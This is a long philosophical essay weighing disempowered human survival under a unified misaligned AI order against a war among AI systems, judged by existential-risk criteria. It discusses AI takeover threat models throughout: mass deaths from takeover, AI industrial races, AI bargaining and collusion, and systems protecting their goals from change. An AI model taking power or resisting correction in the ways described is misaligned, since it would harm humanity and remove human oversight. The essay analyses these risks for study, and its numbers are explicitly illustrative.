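The most direct argument for counting disempowered survival as acceptable concerns the people who would live in that future. There could be 10¹⁶ of them on Earth alone, all healthy, safe and fond of one another. It seems perverse to say that replacing them all with an empty planet would make no difference to whether things turned out OK.

Most people have never had any influence over the course of civilization. *Levels of Doom* observes that many people today feel both disempowered and OK, and therefore see little difference between permanent disempowerment and a very good future. A medieval farmer had no say in how his kingdom was run, and nobody concludes that his life was worthless. It would be odd to call a comfortable life on Earth a catastrophe because the person living it had no say in what happened in other galaxies.

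Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human under an AI order would lack one of that farmer's protections. Even tyrants have always needed people to grow food, collect taxes and fight, and soldiers and officials could refuse to obey. Regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Powerless individuals therefore had some protection because rulers needed humans as a group. Without it, the fact that powerless people often live well now is weak evidence that they would live well under an AI order. It is still a good reason to think that when powerless people do live well, their lives are worth a great deal.

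The comparison also moves between the individual and the species. One voter has almost no influence, but humans together have nearly all of it now and would have nearly none under an AI order. Whether that loss matters apart from its effects on particular people is a separate moral question, which intuitions about whether the farmer had a good life cannot settle.

The interests of people now alive may also favour the inclusive reading. On a person-affecting view of ethics, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and failing to create future people harms nobody. The 10⁵² future lives that would never exist are then not a loss, and the choice depends on how the billions now alive fare. They would probably rather live under an AI order than die in a war.

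Bostrom answers that with mature technology, people might live indefinitely, as software or in bodies that doctors could repair without limit, and the amount of life available to them would be proportional to the physical resources they controlled. A small share of the cosmos would therefore mean a shorter life for people now alive than they could have had. So he argues that even someone with a person-affecting view should judge a future by how much value it is likely to produce over the rest of the universe's lifetime, and not by conditions just after technological maturity.

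The answer is sound, but his own figures suggest that it is not enough to establish a catastrophe. In a note, he cites an estimate that a star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and he assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ human minds at once. If ten billion people shared it for the five billion years he assumes an average star lasts, each would get 5 × 10²⁴ years of experience. Even if other people or machines owned billions of galaxies, it is difficult to see someone with that much life ahead as the victim of a catastrophe.

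If a less generous order kept humans on Earth and refused them the medicine to live longer, everyone alive would lose something enormous. *Levels of Doom* says a future would not be good for humanity if it let people die unwillingly of old age or disease. A person-affecting view can therefore count some comfortable captivities as catastrophes, but only for reasons the captives themselves could complain about.

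### Definitions that measure lost value

If "existential catastrophe" meant only extinction, disempowered survival would automatically be OK. Greaves rejects that definition as too narrow, because people who study existential risk also worry about similarly bad outcomes that don't involve extinction. One of her examples is an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world and leaves most future people in very poor conditions. Her examples don't include a comfortable population with no power, but a massive reduction in the future population could qualify as an existential catastrophe if it massively reduced total welfare.

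The definition with the 90% or 50% threshold depends on how much value an event actually destroys. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by how much would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct immediately, so extinction has a value of zero. Suppose, for illustration, that disempowered survival is worth 30% as much as flourishing. An event that replaced flourishing with disempowered survival would then destroy 70% of the value, which makes it an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not the 90% threshold. Greaves regards the concept itself as somewhat vague or arbitrary, so neither threshold is more correct than the other.

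Other definitions depend on how an event changes humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of most expected value", in the wording discussed in the paper's LessWrong thread. One reader there says that people normally want the concept to cover getting stuck on a path that stops further progress, even if billions of people have good lives on it. That supports premise 2. But one of the authors explains that the definition deliberately lets the person using it decide what counts as value. Someone who cares mainly about the people on the path could therefore use the same definition to conclude that getting stuck there is not an existential catastrophe.

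Combining a definition of this kind with maxipok causes a further difficulty, because most of humanity's prospects may already be gone by the time anyone faces the choice between war and unification. Suppose that disempowered survival is worth nothing, and that humans had a 50% chance of flourishing before the AI systems became powerful but have at most a 3% chance once only war and unification are left. At least 94% of the expected value has then been lost, so the existential catastrophe has already happened. If an OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, no outcome can now be OK, not even one in which humans are lucky and flourish after a war. Maxipok would then give no reason to choose either option over the other.

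Counting only future catastrophes could repair this, but the results are strange. If the systems are already at war and disempowered survival is worth nothing, a peace treaty that created the unified order would lower the chance of flourishing from 3% to 0.1%. This would destroy 97% of the remaining expected value, making the peace an existential catastrophe. If disempowered survival is instead worth half as much as flourishing, the expected value of the unified order is about 45% of the value of a flourishing future, and that of the war is about 17%. Starting a war after the unified order was established would then destroy roughly 63% of the expected value, so the war would be the catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

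Maxipok therefore works better with a definition that classifies whole outcomes by how they turn out. But no definition that measures lost value can by itself settle whether disempowered survival counts as acceptable, because anyone applying it must first decide how much such survival is worth.

### Choosing while unsure of the classification

A reasonable person could read all this and remain undecided. Let c be such a person's credence, or degree of belief, that disempowered survival is an OK outcome. The overall chance of an OK outcome is then f + c·d, with f and d standing, as before, for the chances of flourishing and disempowered survival. The strict reading is the case where c is 0, and the inclusive reading is the case where c is 1. In the illustrative case:

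Unified AI order: 0.1% + 89.9% × c

AI war: 3% + 27% × c

The calculation is the same as for the chance of release, so unification is the better choice once c exceeds 0.029/0.629, or about 4.6%. Someone who was 95% sure that disempowered survival is a catastrophe would still have to prefer the unified order, because its chance of an acceptable outcome would be about 4.6%, compared with 4.35% for war.

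The threshold is low because the illustrative war adds only a small chance of flourishing but a large chance of extinction. In general, the threshold is the increase in the chance of flourishing divided by the decrease in the chance of disempowered survival. If the war had a 30% chance of flourishing and a 43% chance of extinction, with disempowered survival still at 27%, the threshold would be about 48%.

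The formula also assumes that disempowered survival is equally likely to be acceptable in both futures. A war might leave its survivors with crueller masters or a ruined planet. If disempowered survival after a war could never be acceptable, unification would be the better choice once c in the unified future exceeded about 3.2%. Within each future, c is an average over very different lives. Someone who was certain that the zoo is a catastrophe, but thought the comfortable Earth had an even chance of being acceptable, would put c at 5% if one in ten disempowered populations lived on a comfortable Earth.

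A more debatable assumption is that doubts about value can be multiplied with doubts about facts. Some people would rather act on whichever moral view they find most likely. They would follow the strict reading whenever c was below 50%, so in the illustrative case they would choose the war even at 49%. This is uncomfortable because a tiny change in c around 50% would reverse a choice that changes the risk of extinction by 60 percentage points. Multiplying avoids the sudden reversal, but it treats an outcome with a probability c of being OK as equivalent to a chance c of getting an outcome that is certainly OK. Bostrom says that people clearly should take moral uncertainty into account, but that exactly how to do so is an open question.

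Some of his advice seems to favour the strict reading. He says that if people know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, they can count it as an existential risk, even if it would not in fact be bad. Disempowered survival fits that description. But calling it a risk doesn't mean treating it as a certain catastrophe. The formula already counts it as a risk by giving a weight of 1 − c to the possibility that such a future is a catastrophe.

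Bostrom's example also lacks the tradeoff that makes the AI case difficult. He imagines an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant consequences. People are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but they are sure that losing it would not be good, so they have a reason to prevent the event and no reason to allow it. In the illustrative AI case, avoiding a possible catastrophe means accepting a much greater chance of extinction. With c at 20%, the unified order has about an 18% chance of an OK outcome and the war about 8%. Someone would choose the war only if they rounded that 20% down to zero.

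## Whether an AI order could be acceptable without human flourishing

According to premise 3 of the argument for war, no outcome could be OK if humans failed to flourish, whatever the AI systems might build. Bostrom's definitions give that premise little support.

### Who belongs to "humanity"

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in her paper *‘Humanity’* that the Cambridge English Dictionary defines humanity as all living human beings taken together. Bostrom instead uses the word for Earth-originating intelligent life, and he suggests in a note that "intelligent" could mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. AI systems that could fight over a planet and settle space would presumably qualify. A war that killed every biological human would then cause "human extinction" in his sense only if the AI systems also destroyed one another.

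Bostrom's examples support the same conclusion. In one, machines replace biological minds and become very rich and capable, but are not conscious. He classes this future as a flawed realization rather than an extinction. The flaw is the lack of consciousness, since there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. He does not say that replacement by conscious machines with good lives would be acceptable, but his definition does not rule it out, and he thinks that permanently preventing humans from changing their biological nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

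He doesn't accept every intelligent successor, though. He warns that if another intelligent species evolved on Earth after humans died out, it might lack the qualities people have reason to value. Machines could lack them too. An AI order, like human captivity, is therefore acceptable only if it achieves more than a small part of the value that was possible.

Toby Ord defines humanity somewhat more narrowly than Bostrom. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, quotes him as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his reason for focusing on humans, which is that they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. A system could be capable of science and conquest without responding to moral reasons, so it could belong to humanity in Bostrom's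 sense but not in Ord's.

Sauchelli asks whether an AI could literally be one of us, and the answer depends on what kind of thing a person is. According to animalism, people are biological organisms, so no non-biological machine could be one of us. On the psychological approach, people are minds that persist through things like memory, character and plans. This still excludes machines if a mind needs an organic brain, but if it needs only the right pattern of causes and effects, as functionalists believe, AI systems might be some of us. Sauchelli is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have the kind of consciousness that people have.

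Whether an AI counts as one of us matters less for maxipok than it may seem. A human tyrant is one of us, but that doesn't make a future under the tyrant good. Sauchelli also accepts that an AI outside humanity might deserve moral recognition. Defending premise 3 would require arguing that an AI civilization would have little value, or that its value is irrelevant.

### What would make an AI civilization worth having

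Consciousness is the usual first requirement, because on many views nothing can go well or badly for a thing that has no experiences. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes possible minds that have very sophisticated agency but no experiences, and others whose experiences never feel good or bad. If pursuing goals is enough to make a being matter morally, the members of Bostrom's unconscious civilization might matter. Otherwise, a world of conscious but emotionless machines may be hardly better than a world of unconscious ones.

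Conscious machines could also have terrible lives, which would make an AI order worse than one without consciousness. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and a system indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain if that were the easiest way to make them effective.

Even if the AI systems lived well, it would still matter what they did with everything else. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the common intuition that people should be happy for their AI descendants, whatever they choose to do. Christiano rejects this intuition and distinguishes between an AI that can suffer, and so deserves decent treatment, and an AI whose goals it would be good to see achieved. He thinks the goals matter most for the long-run future. People with the intuition tend to see AI systems as children, but he finds it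 just as accurate to compare them to companies. A company that spread through the galaxies in pursuit of profit would not obviously be doing anything worthwhile.

Goals matter so much because the systems would pursue them on a large scale. Suppose a conscious and contented system wants only to make paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. Its own happiness has some value. But it would turn nearly all the matter it could reach into paperclips, and it would create other happy minds only if they helped with the work. Those minds would probably have less than a tenth of the value that the same resources could have supported.

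*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that this stereotype has too much influence. Based on a Twitter poll, its author suspects that the stereotype is a major reason many effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) expect unaligned AI to produce very little value in utilitarian terms. A Twitter poll is weak evidence about why people believe something, and a belief formed for bad reasons can still be true. But the complaint has some force, because systems that learn from human writing might keep some human moral concerns even if their goals conflict with human interests.

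Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and revise their values as a result. The essay suggests that these systems might fill space with extremely happy digital minds while humans kept the resources nearby. This would be disempowered survival, because humans would have no control over most of civilization, but the future as a whole might be magnificent.

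However, a misaligned order is unlikely to meet the essay's conditions for a handover. Under these conditions, humans should first have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, and the systems should be willing to change their values. In the choice between war and unification, the systems have already taken power against human interests. Sauchelli also cites Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence may protect its existing goals in order to achieve them. A misaligned order could turn out to be good, but nobody would have checked the systems' values beforehand, and the systems would have a reason not to improve them.

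The essay's argument also implies that even a future in which humans flourish might not be an OK outcome. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if humans keep control, nobody will direct the world by any consistent set of moral values. The essay's guess is that such a world would have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed a reasonable compromise among moral theories, which would itself have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. Anyone who judges AI civilizations by how much value they achieve has to judge human ones the same way. If these guesses are right, a free and happy human future would achieve under 1% of the possible value and fail the same test as the zoo, so a 3% chance of human flourishing could not be counted as a 3% chance of an OK outcome.

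### Loyalty to the human project

Someone could accept that an AI civilization might be full of value but deny that it would be an OK outcome, because they think an acceptable future has to continue something that humans began. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports growing momentum for the opposing idea that AI should succeed humanity, and calls its supporters "successionists".

The post *Why I am not a successionist* argues for continuity with a story about chimpanzees. In the story, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The author thinks this is a different kind of process from chimps evolving into humans, and would rather see actual human descendants spread across the planets, even if they did so more slowly and with less total welfare. The story is persuasive, although some of its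 effect may come from the sterilization, which presumably happened without the chimps' consent.

Finneron-Burns, as quoted by Sauchelli, defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so by her definition humanity continues only if human bodies do. She argues that people may care whether the beings that continue to exist and achieve things have human bodies. Sauchelli replies that this bodily kinship can guide rational choices only if there is a strong enough reason to care about it.

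An argument from Robert Adams, which Bostrom quotes, may give a reason to reject an AI order without human flourishing. Adams thinks that people care about the shape of their lives as a whole, not only about how pleasant each part is, and that the shape of human history similarly matters apart from the total or average quality of life at any time. A civilization that began by killing or sidelining all humans would be a strange continuation of that history, however happy its members were. Adams adds that even beings from another planet would owe the shared human project respect if they had some understanding of it. AI systems would presumably owe it the same respect, so they would do wrong by taking the future away from humans.

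But the argument doesn't clearly exclude machines. AI systems could carry on much of the project, such as its science and philosophy, though not people's hopes for their own grandchildren. They might start from what humans had written, much as Rome went on copying Greek sculpture after conquering Greece. Adams presents loyalty to the project as a reason for and against policies, and he doesn't say how much of the project has to survive for a future to be acceptable.

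Nesov draws a clearer boundary in a footnote to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He defines the future of humanity as the developments and minds that originate in modern human civilization, which may eventually include few biological humans or none. He excludes sufficiently alien AI systems unless the future of humanity properly understands them and, on reflection, endorses them as a good part of itself. This would admit any machine civilization that wise human descendants welcomed, but if a war kills everyone, nobody remains who could endorse what the machines do. Survivors under a unified order could endorse it, but a superintelligence could probably get them to approve of almost anything, so their approval would mean little unless they had reached it freely.

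*Why I am not a successionist* concedes that if human extinction is nearly inevitable, it is worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. Human prospects are almost that bleak in the choice between war and unification, so someone who opposes succession could consistently prefer a good AI order to a worthless one. That preference makes no difference under maxipok if neither order counts as OK. On the strict reading, the rule would still favour war because it raises the probability of an OK outcome by 2.9 percentage points, even if the unified order were certain to build a wonderful civilization.

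### One set of aims or many

If an AI civilization can count as OK, the choice depends partly on whether war or unification is more likely to produce a good one. Bostrom gives a reason to favour unity with his idea of ephemeral realization, in which a civilization reaches technological maturity and at first uses it well, but has divisions that will inevitably split it into competing factions. The factions may then be impossible to reunite, because the transition to maturity was the last and best chance to form a singleton.

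War between the factions could ruin such a civilization, but so could peaceful competition. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson on a large population of competing machine intelligences. The danger is presumably that systems which spend resources on anything except growth and defence lose out to those that don't, until little besides growth and defence is left. Bostrom also cites Hanson on a race to settle space, in which self-copying machines burn up cosmic resources to get ahead of one another. Bentham's Bulldog shares this worry, and hopes that superintelligent systems could divide space in a way that avoids such a race.

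In the long run, the fighting itself may be the least of these problems. Bostrom estimates that a civilization would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources available to it, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief". A thousand-year war that left a good order behind would therefore be a negligible delay for an AI civilization. The greater danger is that war would favour the wrong systems. The victor would hold power because it fought well, and a system that paused to examine whether its aims were worth having would probably be at a disadvantage.

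However, Bostrom's argument concerns a civilization that starts well, and a misaligned order may have no value for competition to erode. If every system aims at something like paperclips, a wasteful race only means fewer paperclips. If their aims involve mass suffering, the waste is an improvement because it reduces the suffering. Splintering is therefore a reason to avoid war only to the extent that a unified order had some chance of being good.

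A unified order has the opposite danger, that one bad set of aims could prevail everywhere, and the mistake might be subtle. Bentham's Bulldog compares two plausible theories of population ethics. According to totalism, a population is better the greater its total welfare. According to critical-level theories, an extra happy life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose total welfare is greatest when there are vast numbers of lives that are only slightly good. A totalist might then think the critical-level ideal has about 1% of the possible value, while a critical-level theorist might think the totalist ideal is worse than nothing. A well-intentioned unified order that chose the wrong theory could lose almost all the value it could have achieved. Bostrom similarly imagines a reliable genie that grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed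 on the wish, the future they chose could turn out to be dismally flawed.

Dividing the universe among several systems would spread this risk. Suppose ten systems receive equal shares and each has an independent 10% chance of having worthwhile aims. The chance that at least one has good aims is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a future is OK when it keeps at least a tenth of the possible value, one good system is just enough, so division is much safer than giving everything to a single system with a 10% chance of good aims. If a future has to keep half the value, at least five of the ten systems need good aims, and the chance of that is only about 0.16%. If a race for space used up a few percent of the resources, one good system would no longer be enough to keep a tenth of the value. At least two would be needed, and the chance of that is about 26%.

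But war need not divide the universe. If one system conquers the rest, its aims prevail everywhere. Ten systems could also divide the universe peacefully by an unbreakable treaty, which would count as unification. A bargain may be more likely than a war to preserve several sets of aims.

### Combining the chances

To compare the two futures on this wider standard, let a be the chance that the AI order is valuable enough to be OK in itself, given that humans do not flourish. If captivity alone is still a failure, then:

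Chance of an OK outcome = f + (1 − f) × a

Here f is again the chance of human flourishing. Multiplying a by 1 − f avoids counting any outcome twice. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a is 10% for the unified order and 5% for the order a war leaves behind:

Unified AI order: 0.1% + 99.9% × 10% = 10.09%

AI war: 3% + 97% × 5% = 7.85%

Under the strict reading, war has a 3% chance of an OK outcome and unification only 0.1%, but under the wider standard unification has the better chance. If captivity also counted as OK, unification's lead would be even larger, at 91% to 33.5%.

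The reversal depends on a being higher for the unified order (10%) than for war (5%). If a were the same in both futures, war would stay ahead for any value below 100%. With a at 5% for war, unification leads only if its own a is above about 7.8%. Someone unsure whether an AI civilization can count at all could multiply the second term in each sum by their credence that it can. Unification would then be the better choice only if that credence were above about 56%, compared with a threshold of 4.6% for disempowered survival.

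The war figure is based on the assumption that some AI order always survives. If the systems destroyed one another in a fifth of the wars that did not lead to human flourishing, the total for war would fall to 6.88%. The gap would widen further under Nesov's condition that an AI order can count only if humans survive to endorse it. If they endorsed every valuable order, the totals would be 9.09% for unification and 4.35% for war.

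Unification can also come out ahead without any assumption that unity itself leads to better aims. A system that spares humans when it could easily kill them may well care about something beyond its own projects. Suppose an AI order has a 10% chance of being valuable if humans survive without power and a 2% chance if they die out, whether or not there was a war:

Unified AI order: 0.1% + 89.9% × 10% + 10% × 2% = 9.29%

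AI war: 3% + 27% × 10% + 70% × 2% = 7.1%

Unification is the better choice here because it leaves more humans alive. But extinction in a war is weaker evidence that the AIs have bad aims, because humans may die in fighting that has nothing to do with them. If an order that followed extinction in war had a 6% chance of being valuable, war's total would rise to 9.9% and war would again be the better choice. All of these totals assume that war gives humans a 3% chance of flourishing.

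## Whether war gives humanity the better chance

In the illustrative case, the 3% chance of human flourishing after a war is the product of three probabilities. Some humans have to survive the fighting (30%). If they do, the war has to end without a victor or an alliance that shuts them out of power for good (20%). If nobody shuts them out, they still have to regain control over their future (50%).

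0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

The same steps give the rest of the war row. Out of a hundred wars, seventy kill everyone. In twenty-four, some humans survive but live under a permanent AI order. In three more, nobody shuts the survivors out of power, but they never regain it. Together, the last two outcomes make the chance of disempowered survival 27%.

Under the unified order, humans survive 90% of the time, and about one in 900 surviving populations ends up free. War cuts the chance of survival to a third of that, but 10% of surviving populations end up free, so survivors are about ninety times as likely to be free. With survival cut by this much, war offers the better chance of flourishing if it more than triples survivors' chance of freedom. Someone who rejects premise 4 has to argue that war is much deadlier than the table shows, or that its survivors would be hardly more likely to end up free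 than the subjects of a peaceful order.

### Surviving the fighting

Wu argues that humans are far less likely to die out among several AI systems than under one. A single ruling system can exterminate humanity whenever it likes. If there are several, one of them may calculate that human extinction would help its rivals more than itself, and step in to prevent it. The systems may also see one another as the greater danger and deal with humans later. Wu doesn't expect any of them to be kind. In his worst case, whether there is one system or many, they first enslave humans and later treat them as obstacles.

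Wu's argument assumes that no system can destroy or control another, which describes a standoff. If it also applied to war, the table's survival figures would be the wrong way round. In a war, a system that protects humans may be destroyed, and it will protect them only while it has forces to spare. The protection also has to work every time. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that the more rogue AI systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. If each of ten systems had an independent 15% chance of being in that position at some point, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one was.

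Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also favour several systems over one, but their argument, too, is mostly about situations other than war. In their view, a world of many systems is safer for humanity the less likely lasting conflict is. They accept that if the risk of conflict were high enough, humanity might be safer gambling once on the values of a single system. So neither argument gives much support to a future in which the systems are already fighting.

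War also gives AI systems more to lose by sparing humans. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI takeover's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. A peaceful order that cared about humans even slightly might accept that, but for a system at war, a month could decide the outcome. Expanding faster gains the systems almost nothing collectively, but it can give the fastest one a much larger share.

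As a rough calculation, suppose two equally matched systems double their industry every month, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size. (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention formulas of this general kind from the economics of conflict.) If sparing humans delays one system by a week, it stays about 15% smaller than its rival and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 42%. If the delay is a month, it stays half its rival's size and its chance falls to 20%. Many agents that would give up a billionth of their wealth for strangers would not accept those odds. Redwood Research lists an industrial race between systems that cannot coordinate among the situations in which an AI's slight concern for humans might not save them.

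Such a race could kill people as a side effect. AI systems rushing to build would take farmland for factories and river water for cooling, and their waste heat might ruin the climate. A unified order at peace could build more slowly or somewhere else.

The usual restraints of war would not help much either. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein discusses how enemies limit their wars by settling on an obvious point of similarity. Each side has cities and civilians, so each can spare the other's. He worries that AI systems fighting humans might have neither, which would leave humans nothing to spare in return. Two AI systems fighting each other could find limits more easily, but those limits would not help humans much. They might agree to spare each other's data centres, for example, which would protect only the people living nearby.

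There are still reasons to expect some survivors. A war causes extinction only if it kills everyone, including people on remote islands, and the combatants would be aiming mainly at each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think cyberattacks would be one of the main ways AI systems compete, and many cyberattacks kill nobody directly. An engineered plague would leave an enemy's computers running, so it would be a poor weapon unless the enemy depended on human workers. However, Redwood Research suggests that an AI system could find human allies useful for a transitional period, and killing them would then be a way to hurt it.

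The 30% in the table has to be an average over all these wars. Suppose half of them never get much beyond a standoff and humans survive 55% of those, while the other half are total wars that humans survive 5% of the time. The average is 30%, but the standoffs account for eleven-twelfths of it. Most of the chance of survival in the war branch may therefore come from wars with little fighting.

### How the war ends

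If one system wins the war, or if the systems make a treaty that none of them can break, humanity still ends up under a unified order, but later and with fewer people. The table is based on the assumption that this happens to four-fifths of surviving populations.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of when a single system wins. The first powerful system prepares an attack on its rival. The second starts later and prepares a defence. The attacker succeeds if the time it needs is shorter than the defender's lag plus the time the defence takes:

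attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes about thirty days to prepare and a defence about three, a rival that starts fifteen days behind will be protected by day eighteen, well before the attack. If the attack takes only six days and the rival is sixty days behind, the rival loses before it has started. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in these timings, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that the chance of a single winner is about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. They argue provisionally that the real timings favour the attacker. In cyberwar, for instance, an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed, although a defender with enough resources may find and repair nearly every weakness.

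However, a leader that wins with its first strike produces a unified order with hardly any war. If the systems are still fighting, the first strike probably failed or never came, which suggests that they are more evenly matched than the model's typical leader and laggard. Continued fighting is therefore modest evidence that the war will be long.

Wu gives further reasons to expect one. A scientific breakthrough takes time to turn into power, and rivals can meanwhile develop a counter, which is usually quicker than achieving dominance. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. A leading system may also run into diminishing returns while the others catch up. It also has to beat every rival. If it has an 80% chance against each of five, and we assume for simplicity that the contests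 are independent, its chance of beating all five is about 33%. The rivals could improve their position further by joining forces.

But even a long-lasting balance can end. If it had a 1% chance each year of collapsing into a single order, it would have about a 0.7% chance of lasting five hundred years. Humans who relied only on the balance holding would almost certainly lose. They would have to use that time to gain enough power that whatever came next had to include them.

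The systems might also make peace. Goldstein uses a bargaining model of war from the political scientist James Fearon. In the model, two sides want the same resources and fighting destroys some of them, so there is always a division that both should prefer to war. Suppose the resources are worth 100, the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side can expect 50 from war and the weaker side 30. Any settlement that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

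In this theory, wars still happen because the two sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. If the stronger side puts its own chances at 75% while the weaker side thinks the odds are even, the first will demand at least 65 and the second at least 40. These demands total 105, so no settlement can satisfy both. Goldstein applies the theory to war between AI systems and humans, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both obstacles would exist between AI systems too. Each system has a reason to misrepresent its strength. A leader that has extracted a concession could still gain by attacking, so its rival has no reason to concede. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that large gains from trade might give a leader a reason to keep its word.

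Fighting tends to remove the first obstacle, because each side learns how strong the other is. AI systems might then remove the second in ways that human governments cannot, such as by inspecting each other's code or jointly building a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. Humans have no obvious place in such a settlement, which would divide the resources they live on between AI systems that had just learned they could trust each other.

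So the features that would make an AI war short would also tend to close off the future to humans, while those that would prolong it would expose humans to more of the fighting. The 20% chance in the table depends on something in between, perhaps a long and fairly mild conflict in which humans become hard to ignore. Or the AI systems might destroy one another. They depend on electricity, chip factories and long supply chains, which people lived without for almost all of history, so a war could in principle ruin every AI system and leave farmers alive. The destruction would have to be very thorough, because one working copy in a bunker might be enough to start again.

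### Whether survivors could regain power

Wu illustrates humanity's opportunity with a Chinese proverb about a snipe and a clam that fight until a fisherman catches them both. The comparison overstates humanity's position, because the fisherman was already stronger than both animals and their fight only made them easier to catch, whereas humans would be weaker than either AI system. Wu's practical suggestion is more modest. He thinks humans could recover a little and build up their strength in secret while the systems were busy with each other.

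Humanity is perhaps better compared to a small state among great powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and they think humans might do the same even if most of the AI systems were misaligned. Even if it didn't care about people at all, a hard-pressed system that needed them to run mines or repair machinery might offer them territory, weapons or a share in the eventual settlement.

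To get such an offer, humans must have something to contribute. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He argues that strategy stops mattering when one side is vastly stronger, since people who step on an ants' nest lose almost nothing and have no reason to bargain. A superintelligence with its own robots would have as little reason to bargain with human miners. Humans would have to get whatever they could from a coalition early, while some of the systems still needed them.

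AI systems might fight early, and having many rivals makes this more likely. Suppose a system would have a 2% chance of seizing the world if it faced only humans, but it must also beat a growing number of equally capable rivals. Its overall chance is 2% divided by the number of contenders, including itself. If its chance against humans doubles every year while the number of contenders grows by half, its overall chance rises by a third each year, so it should wait. If the number of contenders triples every year instead, its overall chance falls by a third each year, so it should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. Weak systems with many rivals therefore have a reason to make such attacks, and each failure would warn humans and perhaps give them some time to respond.

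An early war might leave fewer survivors, though with better prospects. Redwood Research expects less powerful AI systems to kill a larger proportion of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning otherwise. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people. If humans had only a 10% chance of surviving an early war, but then a 40% chance of escaping a permanent order and a 75% chance of regaining power, they would have the same 3% chance of flourishing. Multiplying the most hopeful figures for each step would overstate that chance, because the figures come from different kinds of war.

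If the systems destroyed one another, human survivors would face no competitor, but they would have to rebuild with a damaged climate and perhaps very few people. They would still know how to build AI, or could rediscover it, so a society that recovered its industry could lose control to AI again. If this happened to half of the populations that regained control, the 50% in the table would fall to 25%, and the chance of flourishing to 1.5%.

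Even so, premise 4 can hold under considerable pessimism about war. If each of the three chances were only a third as large as in the table, humans would still have about a 0.11% chance of flourishing after a war, slightly better than the 0.1% under the unified order. The figure for the unified order is more fragile because it requires the order to control humanity almost perfectly, and anyone who stipulates such control has largely established premise 4 before considering war.

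### Whether a unified order would let humans live

Whether the powerless humans under a unified order survive makes no difference on the strict reading of maxipok, but it is almost all that matters on the inclusive reading. The table puts their chance of survival at 90%, and people who have thought about the question disagree widely about whether a figure near that is realistic.

Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and that there would be about a 25% chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. Most of that chance, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion that destroys the conditions humans need. Systems that wanted to kill humans, or to alter them so much that it amounted to killing them, contribute about 4 points. If industrial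 expansion does not kill everyone, the takeover itself has about a 5% chance of doing so. If humanity survives, about 35% of people die on average.

These figures depend mainly on whether the AI systems would care about humans at all. According to Redwood Research, systems with complete power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect. But because sparing humans takes so few resources, a very weak motive could be enough. Redwood Research puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85%, and the chance that a weak motive would fail to save humans from industrial expansion at about 20%. Together, these give a roughly 70% chance that a weak motive exists and is enough. A much stronger motive, which has perhaps a 30% chance of existing, would protect humans in some of the remaining cases.

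The motive to keep humans alive could come from training, which might leave the systems with some preference about what happens to people. It could also come from trade, since an AI civilization might one day meet aliens who would pay to have humans kept alive. Redwood Research also includes acausal trade, in which agents that never interact still cooperate because each can work out how the other would behave.

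A reader replying to the notes accepts this reasoning but gives only a 10–15% chance that the systems would care even a little. The reader assigns about 1% to preferences from training, about 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of reality who had solved the alignment problem, and 5–10% to trade of either kind with aliens. The reader thinks that training an AI system to keep caring about actual humans once it was superintelligent would require alignment work to go so well that there would have been no takeover. Changing the chance of a weak motive from 85% to 12% in Redwood Research's calculation lowers the chance that such a motive exists and suffices from 70% to about 10%.

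The reader's argument seems too strong as applied to training. A system might fail to value human freedom, or most of what makes human lives good, and still have a crude reluctance to destroy the people already there. That reluctance could be enough, since sparing them would take less than a billionth of the system's resources. But a crude motive could also be satisfied by a crude substitute. The reader expects a system with some distorted remnant of concern for humans would nearly always simulate simplified people who praised its work all day. Nobody has a superintelligent system to observe, so both sides are extrapolating from general ideas about how goals form.

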